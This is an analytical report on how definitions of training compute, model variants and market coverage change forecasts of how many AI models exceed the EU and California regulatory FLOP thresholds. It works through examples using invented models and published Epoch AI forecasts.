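China's rules for generative AI set no compute threshold. Since August 2023, providers have had to complete a security assessment and a filing for services open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, reported 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and the total had reached 346 by the end of March 2025. During 2024, the regulator's local offices also registered 105 applications or features that used an already filed model, for example through an API.

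Each entry in the public list of filings gives a model's name and provider, so the list is closest to a count of named products. A small specialised chatbot adds as much to the count as a frontier model. If A offered M-chat and M-reason as two modes of one assistant in China, it might need only one filing. B might need a separate filing for a public legal service based on M-law. A hospital that used M-med only internally would not need to file.

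At the end of 2024, China had about 15 times as many filed services as there were models worldwide trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most of the filed services were therefore either much smaller models or products built on the same large ones. A forecaster could use the filings to track how many generative AI products reach the Chinese public, but would need separate information on training compute and base models to compare the filings with Epoch AI's dataset.

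## Recalculating the forecast under each definition

The published forecasts by Epoch AI and by Kumar and Manning each cover one kind of count. Converting their figures to another definition takes a few lines of arithmetic. The result depends mostly on how many releases come from each base model and on how close the threshold is to the largest training run. The converted figures are new calculations and rest on rougher assumptions than the published forecasts.

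### The six invented models

Company A's base model M and the five models derived from it can add from zero to six models to a count, depending on the definition. The counts in the table assume, as before, that M-mini starts from random weights and is trained on private data.

| Definition | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training runs, by pre-training compute | 1 | 0 |
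| Every release, by pre-training compute | 5 | 0 |
| Pre-training runs, by the highest cumulative total of any version | 2 | 1 |
| Every release, by cumulative compute | 6 | 2 |
| European Union, July 2025 guidelines | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| California, frontier models | 5 | 2 |
| California, frontier developers | 2 | 1 |

The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the Californian one is 10^26, so the figure for the other threshold in each of those rows is hypothetical. The European result above 10^26 is uncertain because the guidelines do not specify whether M's total includes the compute that A added for M-reason.

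Counting every release instead of every run raises the number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 1 to 5, but adds none above 10^26 FLOP, because M's pre-training alone stays below that level. Including later compute while still counting runs gives 2 models above 10^25 FLOP and 1 above 10^26. Only both changes together put two models, M-reason and M-law, above 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster therefore cannot calculate the two effects separately and add them.

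The Californian count of developers above 10^26 FLOP leaves out company B. The California Department of Technology says the definition should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which supports leaving it out.

### Counting variants

If each base model leads to v releases, including the base model itself, and each release inherits the base model's compute, then N base models above a threshold give about v × N releases above it. DeepSeek's four recent pre-training runs led to four releases each on average. At that rate, Kumar and Manning's median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 becomes 324, and their median of 165 above 10^25 becomes 660. DeepSeek's runs ranged from two to nine releases each, which would give 162 to 729 models above 10^26.

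The multiplier has to be the average for models above the threshold, which may be higher than the average for all models. Of the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, 84 are below 10^26. If each of those leads to two releases and each of the 81 larger ones leads to six, there are 654 releases, or just under four per base model. Applying that average to the 81 larger models gives about 320 releases above 10^26 FLOP instead of the correct 486.

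Release timing lowers the total somewhat, because developers release many variants months after the base model. In the earlier hand calculation, 95 base models pass 10^26 FLOP from 2025 to 2028, 38 of them in the last year. With four releases each, the total would be 380. But if only two of the four appear in the base model's first year, the total at the end of 2028 is 304.

Fine-tunes by other companies are harder to include. Epoch AI leaves out the many versions of Llama 3.1-405B, partly because discussions of the AI Act suggested that the law would not cover fine-tunes separately unless they significantly changed the model's risk. Counting every fine-tune would make the average number of releases per base model almost meaningless. If 80 base models have four releases each and one downloadable model has 1,000, the total rises from 320 to 1,320 and the average from 4 to about 16. A forecast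 that includes downstream models needs a minimum size for the modifications it counts, such as the European one-third rule.

A forecaster who adds variants to Kumar and Manning's method must also avoid counting the same pre-training run against the budget more than once. The companies in the example use about 1.55 × 10^26 FLOP on the six models, including the synthetic data for M-mini. The six cumulative totals add up to 4.75 × 10^26 FLOP because five of them include M's pre-training.

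Suppose the world's budget for training released models is 1.55 × 10^27 FLOP and every family resembles M's. That is enough for ten families, or 60 releases. A forecaster who subtracted each release's cumulative total from the budget would run out after about three families and predict only 20 releases.

The remedy is to record two figures for each release: the new compute a developer uses to make it, which is subtracted from the budget, and its cumulative compute, which determines whether it passes the threshold. Variants still reduce the number of base models because they use some of the budget. M's pre-training accounts for about half of its family's compute, so the same budget would be enough for 19 base models if developers made no variants.

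The same error could affect Epoch AI's electricity check, even though its method does not divide a budget. If a forecaster added three variants per base model and counted the full pre-training run again for each variant, the median scenario's apparent demand in 2030 would rise from 50 to 200 gigawatts, twice the expected capacity of all AI data centres. The forecaster might then reject a scenario that was physically possible.

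### Changing the compute rule

A different compute rule changes each model's total. Suppose it multiplies every total by the same factor f. A model with compute C then passes a threshold T if

f × C > T, which is the same as C > T / f

Doubling every model's compute has the same effect on the count as halving the threshold. If a definition multiplies every model's compute by f, a forecaster can find the new count above a threshold T by counting the models above T / f in the original forecast.

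Kumar and Manning give medians for thresholds a factor of ten apart, so the values in between require interpolation. The calculation here assumes that the count follows a straight line between two thresholds when both axes are logarithmic. For f between 1 and 10, the formula is

N(10^26 / f) = N(10^26) × [N(10^25) / N(10^26)]^(log₁₀ f)

where N(T) is the number of models above T. For the end of 2028 and a doubling of compute, this gives 81 × (165 / 81)^0.301, or about 100. If f is below 1, the calculation uses the medians for 10^26 and 10^27 instead.

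| Compute of every model | Models above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2026 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast | 24 | 81 |
| 30% higher | 27 | 88 |
| Doubled | 34 | 100 |
| Halved | 11 | 58 |

The interpolation adds some error. If models are spread evenly over each order of magnitude, as assumed in the hand calculation, doubling the compute gives 106 models in 2028 instead of 100.

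The percentage change is larger in 2026 because the threshold is closer to the frontier. If models are spread evenly, the number of new models above the threshold in a year is proportional to log₁₀(L / T), where L is the compute of the largest model. Multiplying all compute by f adds log₁₀ f to that distance, so the count changes by the fraction

log₁₀ f / log₁₀(L / T)

In the hand calculation, the largest model of 2025 uses 4.6 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and doubling all compute raises the number of models above the threshold that year by 45%. By 2028 the largest model uses 320 times the threshold, and the same doubling raises the number by only 12%. Doubling adds about the same number of models in both years, but many more are already above the threshold in 2028.

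In April 2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have multiplied the number of known models above it by about 15. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, the same change only about doubles the count, from 81 to 165. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家, and it now recommends 10^25. How many models that change would add to a regulator's list depends heavily on the year it takes effect.

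Because the largest known model used only 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, doubling every model's compute would raise the number of new models in 2026 by about 31%, compared with 24% if the frontier had grown as fast as the hand calculation assumed. If the slower growth continues, the choice of compute rule will matter for longer.

### Plausible values of the compute factor

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Including the rest would have multiplied a model's total by at most 1.11, which raises the 2028 forecast from 81 models to 84. If post-training makes up 20% of training compute, as Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1, the factor is 1.25 and the forecast rises to 87.

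Composer 2 is a much more extreme case. If its base model accounts for only a quarter of its compute, the factor is 4. Applying that factor to every model would give about 124 models by the end of 2028. But one company's coding model is a poor basis for such a large adjustment, and a range of 1.1 to 2 seems more reasonable for an industry-wide forecast. The upper end allows for synthetic data as well as post-training.

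The factor also varies between models. Doubling every model's compute adds about 19 models to the 2028 count. If only half of the models just below the threshold have enough post-training to double their compute, about ten cross it and the count is 91. The count therefore depends more on the factor for models pre-trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP than on the industry average.

Errors in public estimates can push the count in the opposite direction. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov cut his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series to about a quarter after Anthropic's disclosure. If every estimate behind Kumar and Manning's forecast were four times too high, the forecast would fall from 24 models to about 5 for the end of 2026, and from 81 to about 42 for 2028. The figure of 5 is close to the three or more models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP. This could easily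 be a coincidence, because developers also disclose less than they used to, and an error in the estimates for Anthropic's models does not imply the same error for other developers.

Better algorithms can have a similar effect even when every estimate is right. Nesov guesses that recent methods give about three times as much effective compute, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would now take 10^26. If all developers used the gain to train equally capable models with less compute, the 2028 count would fall from 81 to about 48. Developers may prefer to use the same compute to train better models.

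The number format also affects the forecast, because a threshold counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Nesov's earlier estimate for Opus was in 8-bit operations, and his new one assumes 16-bit training. He writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with the usual two times on older chips. A forecast that starts from hardware, as Epoch AI's does, could therefore give totals for the same data centre that differ more than fourfold depending on the format. Epoch AI allows for part of this by letting the H100's peak speed range from the 16-bit to the 8-bit figure.

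Even a large difference between compute estimates does not change the category of a model far from a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model family, follows the European method and puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming that the chips ran at peak speed throughout would give 7.1 × 10^23, about 1.5 times as much. Both totals are above 10^23 and far below 10^25, so the model's legal category is the same either way. Only a model whose total is within a factor of 1.5 of a threshold could change category.

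In Kumar and Manning's method, a compute factor applied to model sizes must also be applied to the compute budget. If post-training counts towards each model's size, the budget that the method divides up must include the compute developers use for post-training. Doubling the size of every model without doubling the budget would halve the number of models in each band, and the forecast would fall when it should rise.

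### Coverage and markets

Two filters produce the fourfold gap in Epoch AI's coverage above 10^23 FLOP. Excluding models that are not notable cuts the number of models by a factor of 2.1, and requiring a compute estimate cuts it by a further factor of 1.9.

Near the frontier, the only adjustment that matters is for models without compute estimates. Epoch AI's extrapolations for 2025 imply 1.44 notable base models for every one with an estimate, and at its growth rates the ratio falls to about 1.37 in 2026. If the models without estimates used about as much training compute as the others, Epoch AI's median forecast of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 becomes about 42. The adjustment could be larger, since developers of the biggest models are the most secretive.

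By 2030, the fourfold gap could apply at 10^26 FLOP, but not to all 235 models in the median forecast, because more than 100 of them are above 10^27 FLOP and so closer to the frontier. Multiplying the remaining 135 or so by four and adding back the other 100 gives roughly 640. This is probably still too high, because some of the 135 will have come out in 2026 or 2027, when they were near the frontier and likely to enter the dataset.

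Removing models that are unavailable in a given market has a smaller effect, at least for Europe. Four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 FLOP come from Chinese companies: Doubao-pro, Pangu Ultra and two versions of GLM-4. If none of the four were available in the EU, the European count would be 12% lower. The reduction could be larger, because the 22 models that Epoch AI cannot rule out include Chinese video generators such as Kling and Seedance, or smaller, because Chinese developers offer some of their models abroad.

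With these adjustments, the 2028 forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP can be converted by hand to an approximate European count. If each model's compute is 30% higher under the Commission's rules, about seven more models exceed the threshold. Removing 12% of the new total leaves about 151. The later deadline for older models will have passed by 2028. The estimate does not account for rebuttals, designations or large downstream modifications.

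The estimate of 151 is close to the original 165 because the EU, like the forecasters, does not count a developer's variants of its own model separately. If the EU counted every release, and each base model had four, the estimate would rise from 151 to about 600.

California's reporting rule is harder to convert because it applies to "any new or substantially modified frontier model", as National Law Review puts it, so the count depends on how many updates are substantial modifications. The hand calculation gives 38 new base models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Assuming each leads to four releases (an original and three updates), all in California that year, the number of reports is 38 if no update is a substantial modification, 95 if half are, and 152 if all are.

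### When the definition matters more than investment

Epoch AI's scenarios help gauge the size of these effects. The table shows each low and high result as a multiple of the relevant baseline, so a value of 2 means twice as many models.

| Source of the difference | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scenarios, start of 2027 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's scenarios, start of 2030 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
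| Kumar and Manning's 90% interval, end of 2028 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Compute halved or doubled, end of 2026 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Compute halved or doubled, end of 2028 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Two to nine releases per base model | 2 | 9 |
| Coverage, about three orders of magnitude below the frontier | 1 | 4 |
| No Chinese models on the market | 0.88 | 1 |

All rows except the one on coverage and the one on Chinese models concern the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

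Counting variants is the only choice that can, by itself, change the forecast by more than the gap between Epoch AI's median and aggressive scenarios, however far the threshold is from the frontier. With three releases per base model, the median forecast for 2030 becomes 705, above the aggressive scenario's 528. The coverage gap can also have a larger effect than the choice of scenario, but only for thresholds far below the frontier. Halving compute in 2026 lowers the count from 24 to 11, nearly as large a drop as moving from Epoch AI's median scenario to its conservative one.

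The scenarios combine three inputs, so they do not show the effect of investment alone. In Epoch AI's method, more investment in the largest run moves every model to a higher level of compute, which changes the count in the same way as the factor f. Hardware for the largest run in 2030 costs five times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the median one.

With five times as much spending, Kumar and Manning's median count rises from 24 to about 54 at the end of 2026, and from 81 to about 133 at the end of 2028. These figures exaggerate the effect of investment because the scenarios diverge gradually, so spending would not be five times higher from the start. Even so, the 2028 count is only 1.6 times the baseline, a smaller increase than that from counting two releases per base model.

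Investment affects the forecast more than the definition does when the threshold is near the frontier and the definition changes only the compute total. In 2026, including 30% more compute in that total adds three models, while five times the investment adds 30. The definition matters more as the threshold falls behind the frontier, and the counting rule comes to affect the forecast more than any plausible disagreement about spending.

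Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives better computing technology and continued investment as the reasons more developers could come under the law. A company could also come under the law by repeatedly updating an existing base model, and a forecast of the largest training runs would not show this.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A threshold relative to the largest training run avoids part of the problem. If a new rule doubles the compute of every model, the cut-off doubles too, so the count stays the same. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model works similarly, since it covers models that were among the top five by training compute when they were released, and doubling every total would not change the ranking.

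This only works if the factor is the same for every model. Taking a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra gives a cut-off of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which M-reason and M-law pass with cumulative totals of 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.12 × 10^26. But if that estimate covers only pre-training, and later stages add 30%, including those stages for consistency would raise the cut-off to 1.22 × 10^26, and neither model would qualify.

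A relative threshold also makes the count depend heavily on one estimate. If outsiders have overestimated GPT-6 Astra's compute by a factor of 2.2, the typical error of benchmark-based estimates, the correct cut-off is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and five of the six invented models are above it instead of two. An error in the reference model's estimate affects every comparison, whereas errors in the estimates for many models partly cancel out under a fixed threshold.

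A relative threshold doesn't remove the effect of variants either. Kumar and Manning's medians are 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, but with four releases per base model they become 56 to 64. Under a top-five rule, if M's descendants counted separately, M, M-law, M-reason, M-chat and M-med could take all five places, and a competitor's entirely new model with 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP would then not count as a frontier model. Ranking pre-training runs instead would put the competitor's model in second place.

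Pre-training loss, the measure that Kaplan discusses, does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on it would avoid the question of how to add up post-training compute. But M, M-chat and M-reason share one pre-training run and would have the same loss, even though they behave differently. A forecast using this measure would therefore count only base models.

### Stating a forecast so that others can check it

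Epoch AI describes its target precisely: models with a new training run above the threshold that would qualify for its notable-models dataset after release. A forecaster using any other definition should be equally specific about:

- when two releases are one model, with a decision on a real borderline case such as Composer 2
- which training stages the total includes, whether a variant inherits its base model's compute, and which number format the hardware estimate assumes
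- whether the count includes unreleased and withdrawn models, and which country's market it covers
- the exact date, and whether the figure is a running total or the number of new models in a year
- what the range means, since a set of scenarios is not a probability interval

Publishing the expected count at several closely spaced thresholds, such as 5 × 10^25, 7 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would also remove most of the error from interpolating between powers of ten. Readers who prefer another compute rule could then look up the result for their own factor. A list of the past models behind the forecast, with separate columns for pre-training and later compute, would let them test a different counting rule too.

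Forecasts for the same year are easy to confuse when they refer to different dates. Epoch AI's median of about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP "by 2028" is for the start of that year, while Kumar and Manning's median of 81 is for the end. Epoch AI's median for the end of 2028 would be near 140. The two forecasts can be compared fairly for the end of 2026, with 24 models in one and about 30 in the other.

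Another mistake is to correct for the same thing twice. Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores, which are measured after post-training. These estimates may therefore already include some of the effect of post-training, and raising them by another 30% could overshoot. A similar error can occur when counting variants. Adding 30% for post-training raises the 2028 count from 81 base models to 88, but if only the variants receive that extra compute, the seven added base models are still below the threshold themselves. With four releases per base model, including the base model itself, the correct total is 81 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 345, rather than 88 × 4 = 352.

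Multiplying all the corrections at their highest values gives an unrealistic count. Doubled compute, nine releases per base model and a fourfold coverage gap would raise the count from 81 models to 3,600. But the coverage gap applies mainly to small and obscure models, and there is no reason to think those have as many variants as DeepSeek-V3. A forecaster who wants to combine the corrections should estimate them separately for each order of magnitude of compute and add up the results.

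Small corrections can also make the forecast look more precise than it is. Raising it from 81 to 88 models is reasonable for a law that counts post-training, but Kumar and Manning's 90% interval runs from 45 to 148. The adjusted figure needs an interval at least that wide, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the factor of 1.3.
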